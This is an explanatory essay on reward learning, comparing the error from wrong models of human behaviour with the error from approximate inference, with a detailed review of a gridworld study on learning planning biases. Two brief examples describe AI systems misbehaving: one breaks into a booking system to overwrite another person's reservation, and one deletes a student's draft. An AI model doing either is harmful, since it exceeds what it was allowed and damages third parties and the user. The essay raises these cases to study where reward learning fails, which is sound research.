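# When a better model of people is not worth its inference error

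## Two sources of error in learning what people want

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. Engineers turned to it because goals are hard to write down. An instruction such as "drive comfortably" leaves out most of what its author meant. Roboticists use reward learning to train robots from demonstrations and corrections. Developers of large language models use it when they collect human judgments of sample answers and train a model to give answers like the ones people preferred.

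Every system that learns what people want needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people's choices, ratings or comparisons arise from what they want. It also needs inference machinery, such as a planner, a neural network, a statistical estimator or an optimiser, to turn the human data into an estimate or a trained system. Either can be wrong while the other is fine. A more faithful human model tends to need machinery that is harder to run or to fit, and the errors of the new machinery can do more harm than the errors of the old human model did.

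### A missed deadline

Suppose a student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may not have much wanted to finish, or may have wanted to but planned badly. Such bad planning is common. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. They took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate.

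*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers a student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. What a system concludes about the student's wants depends on its model of people. If it assumes that people act optimally, it must conclude that the student wanted both the lost sleep and the missed deadline. If it assumes that people overvalue the short term (economists call the usual version hyperbolic discounting), it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and it might then try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Only a model that allows for bad forecasts lets the system infer that the student wanted to meet the deadline but misjudged how long the work would take.

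In *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) ran the calculation for a similar case, in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. When the human model assumed that she chooses optimally apart from some random noise, six days of watching her put the task off led to a very high inferred probability that she did not care about it, since a rational person would do it on the first day or never. When the model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the same observations never led to a high probability that she did not care.

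More observations of this sort may not settle the matter. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) compare two imaginary people with thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has consistent preferences over time. The other gives everything after today only 80% of its weight, and faces a slightly different spread of day-to-day hassle costs. On any given day, if neither has paid yet, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. Heidhues and Strack prove that, without further assumptions about those costs, completion times give no information about how strongly a person favours the present, however many are observed. In statistical terms, that preference is not identifiable.

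More generally, any behaviour fits any reward if the human model is unrestricted. Shah and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Armstrong and Mindermann, using a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour the person showed. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, Christiano (2015) assumes unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Working out what the person wants is still an open problem under these assumptions, because somebody has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

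### Reward, policy and the usual human models

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the person's own standards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the policy is the language model.

The standard human model is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it can cover demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with reward r picks option c is

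P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The parameter β stands for reliability. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost always.

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator leaves

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(a) − r(b))))

which is a logistic function of the difference in reward. With β set to 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for pairwise comparisons according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If answer a is worth one unit more than answer b, people prefer it 73% of the time. At a gap of three units the figure is 95%.

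These formulas depend only on the product of β and the reward. A person with β = 2 and a reward gap of one unit chooses exactly as a person with β = 1 and a gap of two units does, so choices alone cannot separate reliability from strength of preference. This is often harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong guess about a demonstrator's randomness only rescales the learned reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the range the method allows, and rescaling does not change the ranking of options. The error is not harmless when reliability varies from one judgment to the next, because no single rescaling can then correct it.

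Reliability does vary, and a recent attempt to deal with it shows how a better human model brings new machinery along. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β:

β = logistic(k·(θ − D))

Here D is the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the judgment, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. A suspect judgment gets a β near zero and barely counts. This plainly describes people better than a constant β does, but nobody observes D, so Horter and colleagues estimate it with a language model. The model's estimates tended to point the wrong way for some kinds of bias, so they used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find those cases and flip the sign. A worse detector, left uncorrected, would have discounted good judgments and kept bad ones. In this case the better model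 of people seems to have been worth its inference error, because on data with simulated biased annotators, the models they trained chose the biased answer less often.

A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Developers then train the policy to score well on it. A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of people, as the bias detector above does. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activations, such as whether a statement the network has just processed is true.

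Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives an example of what goes wrong without it. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The AI system breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name over somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Under a human model that assumes people rate what really happened, that rating counts as approval of the break-in.

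### Why better human models need heavier machinery

In principle, the inference applies Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies each candidate reward's prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. The human model supplies the second probability.

Jeon and colleagues note that this calculation is often intractable. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula has only two terms when a person chooses between two answers, but for a demonstration it has a term for every course of action the person could have taken. With five possible moves at each of twenty steps, that is about 95 trillion terms. Shortcuts exist for small, simple environments. In other environments, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, even finding the best policy for one candidate reward usually takes an approximation, and the inference has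 to consider many candidates.

A richer human model adds to the inference error. If people plan with false beliefs, the calculation has to include their beliefs as well as their goals. If each person has a different bias, the learner has to estimate that bias from the same data it uses to infer the reward. And if the bias is learned rather than specified by hand, a trained network replaces the exact planner.

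Some improvements, however, add little to estimate. Fitting β, where there is a way to determine it, adds a single number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that noisy rationality with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases. Where that holds, an elaborate model of the bias offers less further improvement.

### The break-even condition

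Suppose a system uses a human model h and machinery A to infer what reward a person has, then acts on it. Let L(h, A) be the final loss, meaning how far the outcome falls short of what the person wanted. Let h be a simple human model and h′ a richer one. Let A be exact machinery, which returns the answer the human model implies, given as much data and computation as it needs. Let B be the approximate machinery actually available for h′.

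Moving from h with A to h′ with B pays only if it lowers the loss:

L(h′, B) < L(h, A)

Subtract L(h′, A) from both sides and swap them round:

L(h, A) − L(h′, A) > L(h′, B) − L(h′, A)

A richer model of people meets the break-even condition only if it removes more human-model error than its approximate inference adds in inference error. The reduction in human-model error is measured with exact inference, so that inference error doesn't affect it, and the added inference error is measured with the human model held fixed.

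Some invented numbers, as percentages of the best achievable reward lost:

| | L(h, A) | L(h′, A) | L(h′, B) | Human-model error removed | Inference error added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent machinery | 20 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 5 better |
| Poor machinery | 20 | 8 | 26 | 12 | 18 | 6 worse |
| Little to gain | 20 | 19 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 6 worse |

In both of the bottom two rows, anyone who builds and compares the two systems sees a loss of 20 for the simple one and 26 for the richer one, and rightly keeps the simple one. But in the middle row the richer human model is excellent and inference error outweighs its advantage, so better inference could turn a 6-point disadvantage into a 12-point advantage. In the bottom row, perfect inference would give an advantage of only one point. Distinguishing the two cases requires L(h′, A), the loss with the richer model and exact inference.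 Often nobody can measure it, because if exact inference with h′ were feasible, there would have been no reason to build B.

Simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter invents the people and so knows what they want and how they plan. This is why Shah and colleagues could run an exact planner alongside their learned ones. With real people, L itself is uncertain because we don't know their true reward.

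Inference is often approximate even with the simple human model. Language-model developers, for example, train approximate reward models whichever human model they adopt. The better human model is then worth using only if it removes more human-model error than it adds in inference error.

The choice of loss L also matters, and every term must use the same one. Accuracy at predicting behaviour is a poor substitute for the loss that counts. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks, and so predicts more of them, is right 99% of the time but entirely wrong about what the person wants. A system that infers the goal correctly but makes a few small errors could easily score lower. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*,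 measure the distance between the inferred and the true reward parameters instead of the resulting performance, because some environments amplify tiny disagreements between rewards into large failures. Their choice is reasonable, but a distance between parameters and a percentage of reward lost are on different scales, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

The same problems arise beyond human wants, and Steinhardt and Evans mention a case from the study of language. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers built language models on that theory. Simpler models that treated text as a chain of words, each depending on the few before it, predicted the next word better, even though the theory may well have been right about sentences.

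### Three parts of inference error

"The machinery is inexact" covers several different faults, with different remedies. The usual division comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), who were writing about prediction in general. Their argument passes through four predictors:

- f\*, the best predictor possible;
- f\*_F, the best one within the family F that the chosen method can represent;
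- f_n, the member of F that best fits the n training examples at hand;
- f̃_n, the one the optimiser actually returns when it stops.

Write E(f) for the expected loss of predictor f on new data. The total excess loss is then

E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f\*_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f\*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

with each bracket averaged over the random choice of training examples. The brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. In reward learning, with the human model held fixed, the exact answer under that human model takes the place of f\*.

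A system that learns how optimistic each student is about deadlines might only be able to add up separate scores for sleep, grades and free time. It then cannot represent a student who minds losing sleep only when an exam is near. This is approximation error, and more data will not help. If the system fits a separate level of optimism for every student from three deadlines each, it will mistake bad luck for optimism, which is estimation error. If training ends before the fit has converged, the remaining error is optimisation error.

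Approximation error may be large when a neural network of fixed size stands in for a planner that has to look many steps ahead. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) makes the standard point that this error vanishes for universal approximators, which include many kinds of deep network, and argues that estimation error deserves more attention. This point concerns what networks can represent when they are large enough.

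A larger family F lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because there is more to learn from the same examples. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping the optimiser early saves time but increases the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet therefore ask whether data or computing time is the limit. When data is scarce, it makes sense to optimise until the optimisation error is insignificant, which leaves a trade-off between approximation and estimation error. When computing time is scarce, a less precise optimiser that processes more examples can achieve a lower total error.

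Their main example compares stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor after each example, with ordinary gradient descent, which goes through the whole training set before each adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent is much worse at minimising the training loss, but the time it needs to bring the excess loss within ε of its floor grows only as 1/ε. For ordinary gradient descent, in the least favourable case they consider, the time grows as 1/ε² with a further logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore doubles the time for stochastic gradient descent and more than quadruples it for ordinary gradient descent. The analysis assumes linear models and well-behaved losses, so these rates do not transfer to large networks, but it is probably still true there that the method that best minimises training loss is not necessarily the one that learns best.

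Human judgments are expensive, so developers will often have too little data when learning a reward from them. In this step, a richer human model causes harm mostly by increasing estimation error, because it has more parameters to fit from the same comparisons. Developers then train a policy against the learned reward, which requires no new human judgments and is more likely to be limited by computing time.

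### Why the parts need not add up

The three brackets in Bottou and Bousquet's equation sum to the total by construction, because the terms in between cancel. But removing one part does not, in general, lower the total by the size of that part.

The gain from fixing one source of error depends on which others remain. Suppose a system loses 13 points because its network is too small and it has too little data. A larger network alone would reduce the loss only to 12, because it would overfit the scarce data. More data alone would reduce the loss to 11, and both changes together would reduce it to 8. An engineer who tries one change at a time would see gains of 1 and 2 points and may well give up, although making both changes would gain 5.

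Experiments also tend to measure only some parts of the inference error. If a researcher replaces an approximate planner with an exact one but keeps the same data, the estimation error remains in both runs. The difference between the runs is then a fair measure of the error the approximate planner adds on that data, but not of the whole inference error.

Parts of the error can also be negative. The predictor that fits the training data best is not generally the one that does best on new data, so stopping optimisation early sometimes helps, and the optimisation error is then negative. In reward learning, any of the parts can be negative, because the learning procedure minimises one quantity (usually misfit to human data) and L measures another.

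The same is true of human-model error and inference error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gap between the learned reward and the demonstrator's true reward is the sum of two vectors, one for misspecification and one for estimation. The total error is therefore smaller than the sizes of the two errors added together, unless the vectors point in the same direction. If misspecification raises the estimate of a reward weight by 3 and inference error lowers it by 2, the estimate is off by 1, and fixing only the inference would leave it off by 3. When errors cancel like this, an approximate inference method can work better with a wrong human model than an exact one.

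## Learning a person's planning biases in a gridworld

Nobody can list every human bias, so Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could learn the biases from data while it learned the rewards. They simulated people walking around grids small enough to also run an exact planner, which let them measure how much reward a learned planner loses by being approximate. They wrote in their abstract that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support that claim for half of the simulated people and show the opposite for nearly all the rest.

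### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

In this work, a planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's biases, so an overconfident person and a cautious one can have the same reward but different planners. The system has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy alone.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an irrational agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behavior without further assumptions. For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because p can ignore R and return π. Even knowing what a person would do in every situation would therefore not rule out any reward.

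Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out this cheating planner. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation, running the planner on the reward yields the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that policy. The cheating planner with a reward of zero everywhere is barely longer than that, and so is a planner that always chooses the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with actual goals and biases, takes more code.

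Simplicity also fails to separate a reasonable explanation from one in which the person has the opposite reward and tries to minimize it, because the two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs. These results all depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages.

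The possible harm is large when measured by regret, the reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Behaviour alone cannot rule that reward out. Ruling it out requires what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply.

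### The assumptions that get round it

Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so their code used one neural network as the planner for every grid. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that they had no formal definition of "the same" and that the method relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. The assumption is strong, because people have special habits for particular tasks. It also doesn't rule out that the person is minimising the opposite reward, since they could do that consistently in every grid.

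They therefore also assumed either that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the grids or that the person plans close to optimally. The second option excludes the mirror image because a minimiser is about as far from optimal as a planner can be.

Knowing exactly what somebody wants sounds unrealistic, even for a few tasks. Filan pointed out that economists partly solve this by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever they think of money.

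### A network built like a planner

Both versions need a planner trainable by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error. Shah and colleagues used a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016).

Value iteration is a standard exact planning algorithm. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward available from each square s, and improves all the estimates in rounds:

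Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for making move a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads to square s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Each round extends a reward's influence by one move. Once the estimates settle, the best move from any square is the one with the highest value in the brackets.

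Tamar and colleagues noticed that on a grid, a round of value iteration has the same form as two layers of an image-recognition network. The sum over neighbouring squares is a convolution with one output channel for each move, and its weights represent the discounted transition probabilities. The maximum over moves is a max-pooling layer across those channels. Stacking the pair K times performs K rounds. The weights need not match the true probabilities, so training can also produce a planner that is consistently wrong. For example, if the weights make moves seem more reliable than they are, the planner is overconfident.

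Gradient descent can also adjust the input to such a network. Shah and colleagues inferred rewards by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting a guessed reward until the network produced the policy that the person followed.

Algorithm 1 is for the case in which some rewards are known:

1. Train the network's weights on the grids with known rewards, until it turns each reward into the policy that the person followed there.
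2. Freeze the weights. In each remaining grid, adjust a guessed reward until the network reproduces the person's policy.

Algorithm 2 relies on the person being close to optimal:

1. Simulate optimal people in random grids, and train the network to reproduce their policies.
2. Freeze the weights and infer a first estimate of the reward in each of the real person's grids.
3. Unfreeze the weights, and adjust the weights and the rewards together to fit the person's policies better.

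The last step of Algorithm 2 starts from an optimal planner but does not penalise it for drifting away from optimality. Filan asked why there was no penalty, and Shah replied that starting from an optimal planner was the first idea to come up and that a penalty might well be better. The starting point matters, because without it the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, about what a random reward would earn in grids where good and bad squares balance out.

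### The simulated people

Each grid measured 14 by 14 squares, and walls filled at most half of them. Seven squares had a reward, positive or negative. Every move had some chance of slipping sideways. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithms 8,000 policies for each kind of simulated person, or demonstrator. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of these policies and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards, but had another 7,000 policies from simulated optimal planners for its first step. All results are averages over 10 runs with different random seeds.

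The demonstrators planned in six ways. One was optimal. Two used hyperbolic discounting. The naive one did not foresee temptation and would stop for good at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route to avoid it. A myopic demonstrator looked only a few moves ahead. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping and walked along the edge of dangerous areas, while an underconfident one took wide detours around them. Each type had a noise-free version, which always made the move it ranked highest, and a noisy version, which chose moves by the Boltzmann formula, making twelve demonstrators in total.

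Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by planning perfectly for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the resulting policy collected. To compare learning the bias with assuming one, they also trained the same network to imitate optimal planners, and separately to imitate Boltzmann-rational ones, then inferred rewards through each trained version.

### Replacing the network with an exact planner

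Shah and colleagues then ran a substitution test to see how much of the loss the network caused. They replaced the network with value iteration, slightly softened so that gradients could pass through it, and held the rest fixed. With an optimal demonstrator, this exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and, according to the main text, 86.2% for Algorithm 2.

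The figure for Algorithm 2 looks like a mistake. In the appendix, 86.2% is the score of a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Algorithm 2 is defined as adjusting both together, and that version scored 88.5%. The gap is about ten points with either figure.

Hardly any of this gap comes from the difficulty of learning a bias. The network trained only to imitate optimal planners, which therefore had the right human model for this demonstrator, scored 87.3%. Replacing the exact planner with this network lowered the score by 10.8 points even though the human model was correct in both cases, so the drop is almost entirely inference error.

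A test on an optimal demonstrator cannot measure what a better human model is worth, because this demonstrator has no bias to learn. That requires the scores for all twelve demonstrators, which are in the appendix. The table below averages these scores by group.

| Planner | Human model | Six noise-free | Six noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Network | Optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
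| Network | Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network | Learned with Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network | Learned with Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

The appendix labels the exact planner only as "VI", for value iteration. Its scores vary across demonstrators in much the same way as those of the network that assumes optimality, so the two evidently use roughly the same human model.

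With the network held fixed, learning the bias with Algorithm 1 scored 89.5% on average, compared with 79.7% and 67.0% for the standard assumptions of Boltzmann rationality and optimality. Averaged over all twelve, Algorithm 1 also beat the exact planner by more than 17 points. This seems to conflict with the abstract until the two groups are considered separately.

### Noise-free demonstrators

The exact planner did better than Algorithm 1 for all six noise-free demonstrators. The planner assumed they were all optimal, which was false for five of them, and still recovered 95.8% of the maximum on average, so even a perfect model of their biases could have added at most 4.2 points. With the same assumption, the network averaged 86.6%, which is 9.2 points lower. It also averaged 86.6% when it learned the bias instead. The richer human model falls well short of the break-even condition here,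 and "dwarfed" is a fair description.

The myopic demonstrator left the most human-model error to remove. The exact planner scored 87.5%, its lowest score in this group, because it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator planned optimally. But Algorithm 1 scored only 81.0%.

These biases did little damage partly because of how the grids and scoring work. Shah told Filan that a good score mostly required finding the single best square, because a perfect planner can then walk there and stay. Overconfident and underconfident people take different routes but tend to end up in the same place, and that destination reveals most of what is needed to score well. If the route had mattered as much as the destination, the same biases could have lowered the exact planner's score much more. So the 4.2 points are weak evidence of how harmful such biases are in general.

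### Noisy demonstrators

The result for the noisy group is nearly the reverse. The exact planner averaged 48.1% and Algorithm 1 averaged 92.5%. For the demonstrator that planned correctly but chose its moves with Boltzmann noise, the exact planner recovered 8.7% of the maximum, against 91.4% for Algorithm 1. Inference that assumes optimality treats random steps as deliberate, so it has to fit a reward that explains them. In this group, the exact planner beat Algorithm 1 only on the noisy underconfident demonstrator, where it scored 92.1% and led by less than a point.

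The human model was so wrong in this group that planning exactly hardly helped. When both assumed optimality, the exact planner scored 48.1% and the network 47.4%, a gap of 0.7 points, compared with 9.2 in the noise-free group.

The exact planner had the wrong human model for noisy people, so it would be unfair to conclude that learned planners beat exact ones on them. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is the standard human model and easy enough to use on grids this size. Shah and colleagues did not report one. Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would not need the network and would do better without it. That is plausible, but whether such a planner would beat Algorithm 1, which learns the bias, depends on how much better it would do. The network that assumed Boltzmann rationality averaged 84.8% on the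 noisy group, 7.7 points below Algorithm 1. If exact planning added 9 points, as it did in the noise-free group, the exact planner would narrowly beat Algorithm 1. If it added 5 points, Algorithm 1 would still do better.

The experiments also did not include an exact planner with each noisy demonstrator's true bias, so the split between human-model error and inference error in this group is unknown. For two of these demonstrators, though, the scores limit how large the inference error could be. Algorithm 1 recovered 98.5% of the maximum for the noisy naive discounter and 98.8% for the noisy sophisticated one, so its inference error can hardly have exceeded 1.5 points. The network that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5% on the same two, and an exact Boltzmann planner would have to gain more than 20 points over that network to match Algorithm 1. Learning the bias was therefore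 very probably worth the inference error for these noisy, short-sighted demonstrators.

Learning the noisy overconfident demonstrator's planning biases was not worth it. Algorithm 1 scored 79.2%, below the 84.1% from assuming Boltzmann rationality with the same network.

The appendix also shows that predictive accuracy can be a poor way to choose between methods. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards, and tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. For the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point was the most accurate, at 72.4%, though it had recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The exact planner had recovered 98.1% but was the least accurate, at 25.7%. High accuracy shouldn't be expected on this test, since several moves are often equally good, but the ranking by accuracy is almost the reverse of the ranking by reward recovered.

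### Where the ten points went

Some of the network's error was approximation error, meaning that no setting of its weights could have represented the right planner. Shah told Filan that early versions learned badly for no obvious reason. An attempt to work out by hand which weights would perform optimal value iteration showed that none would. Adding a convolutional layer to the part of the network that processes the reward fixed this, and the trained network then did much better.

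The network probably still had a second limit, because it ran only ten rounds of value iteration, which Shah thought too few to plan optimally. In Tamar and colleagues' gridworld design, each round reaches only the adjacent squares, so rewards more than ten moves away can't affect the plan. Many routes in a 14 by 14 grid with walls are longer than that. Tamar and colleagues chose the number of rounds in proportion to the size of the grid.

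Filan also questioned the human model, because many real biases are false beliefs about the situation, and these demonstrators always saw the grid correctly. Shah answered that a planner can include a step that distorts the true world before planning in it, but conceded that the network had learned something narrower, a single distorted set of movement probabilities for all the grids. By then Shah had also come to think Boltzmann rationality a sensible default. It gives every action some probability and better actions more, which is most of what a human model needs, although a system that uses it will still mistake systematic errors for preferences. Shah was "not at all convinced" that the algorithm would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence, and expected such systems to learn what people want mostly by reading, asking them and checking back.

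### Later attempts

No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison between exact and learned planners. The closest work is *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which reran the gridworld benchmark with the original code for the older methods and added a new one. The new method trains a network on 5,000 policies with known rewards. The network then takes a demonstrator's policy as input and outputs a reward for every square, without learning a planner. Over 30 trials it matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every kind of demonstrator, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe its scores as near the ceiling throughout.

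They suggest that it did better because it avoids a bottleneck. Algorithm 1 has to approximate the demonstrator's planner and then search backwards through that approximation for a reward, so errors can enter at both steps. If this is right, most of the ten-point loss came from the value iteration network and the search through it, and learning a bias from examples need not lose so many points. Their comparison does not include an exact planner, which would have tested this directly.

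Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, as the training data grows, their method approaches the best reward estimate that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer (no approximation error) and that training finds it (no optimisation error), so it shows only that the estimation error vanishes in the limit. With finite data, that error can be severe. In a simulated robotics task, an arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed only an arm circling a spot on the opposite side from the goal. The score measured how much of the distance to the goal the trained robot closed, averaged over time. It was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The method also requires the people it is later used on to behave like those in its training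 data. Because it needs known rewards, it can replace Algorithm 1 but not Algorithm 2.

With real people, the true reward is unknown, so the evidence is harder to interpret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-driving game. The usual method in the field assumes that people plan over the whole future. The paper instead trained several planners that look different distances ahead and share one reward, plus a second network that sets how much weight each planner gets in a given situation. The model's top guess was correct for 64.7% of moves in the crossing game, up from 54.9%, and for 71.8% in the driving game, up from 62.9%. Each round of training took at least four times as much computing time.

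The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions did. Rewards from the old and new methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. Two training runs of the same method, differing only in their randomness, had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88 respectively. The richer human model therefore changed the conclusions about what people wanted little more than a rerun would have, and it is unknown whether the change was an improvement. A network that copied the players without using rewards predicted their moves better than either method.

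Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between assuming a fixed bias and learning an arbitrary one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. In their model, drivers plan well but notice only some of the objects around them, and the bias consists of a few numbers for how readily a driver notices each kind of object. This simplifies the method because one network, trained once to drive well, can stand in for every biased driver. Hiding an object from the network has much the same effect as a driver overlooking it.

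Banerjee and colleagues used exact planning in a small grid and the network in realistic traffic scenes, but did not run both on the same task. All their drivers were simulated, and the system was given the reward and had to infer only the bias. Even with exact planning, some biases were hard to recover. Using 1,000 drivers with 125 trips each, the researchers could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones much better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful to the reward that drivers in this model usually notice one whatever their bias, so their behaviour contains little evidence of the bias for even more accurate inference to use.

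Other recent methods do not learn a planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses an ordinary planning algorithm to infer what a demonstrator intended. Exact inference would have to consider every plan the demonstrator might have followed, so the method compares the demonstration with a limited sample of plausible plans. It keeps an explicit human model, but the sampling introduces some inference error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) quantifies the assumption that people are close to optimal. Someone specifies an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the method keeps every reward consistent with that limit. It does not need to model bias or noise, but it returns a set of rewards instead of a single one, and a cautious limit for a poor demonstrator may leave that set too large to be of much use.

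## What a wrong model of people costs when inference is exact

In Shah and colleagues' forgiving gridworlds, a perfect model of the noise-free people's biases could have added at most 4.2 points of reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a correct human model is worth in other settings. They used environments small enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so that inference error would not affect the main comparison.

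### Biased people modelled as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each made by changing one part of value iteration. An optimistic person, for example, inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one plans only a few steps ahead. The main test used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. The learner watched up to 30 actions and had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had.

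The score was the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the learner's final probability for the true reward. Lower scores are better. If all 64 rewards start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the person's behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. A learner can only do that badly by being confidently wrong. For instance, giving the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Learners with the correct model did somewhat better or worse depending on the person's bias, but using the wrong model made a much larger difference.

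For example, in a five-by-five grid of ice, one reward is close to the person and another is further away. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the distant reward and walks to the near one. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more, because such a person wouldn't otherwise walk to it. A learner that knows the person is myopic correctly concludes nothing about the distant reward, because the person's behaviour contains no evidence about it.

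With the correct model, biased people were often easier to learn from than rational ones. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, some degree of bias gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. A simple case from one of the paper's proofs shows how bias can help. Suppose one action is worth a positive number θ and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices don't show how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger θ is, so θ can be inferred from how often they make mistakes.

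A driving simulation gave a similar result. A car had to merge between two others, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690. The learner knew how far ahead each driver planned, but here it had to approximate the inference by sampling.

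A learner with an imperfect human model often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held when the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and when it mistook a fixed planning horizon for steep discounting or the reverse. This makes the break-even condition easier to meet, since a rough model of a bias is simpler to build than a precise one.

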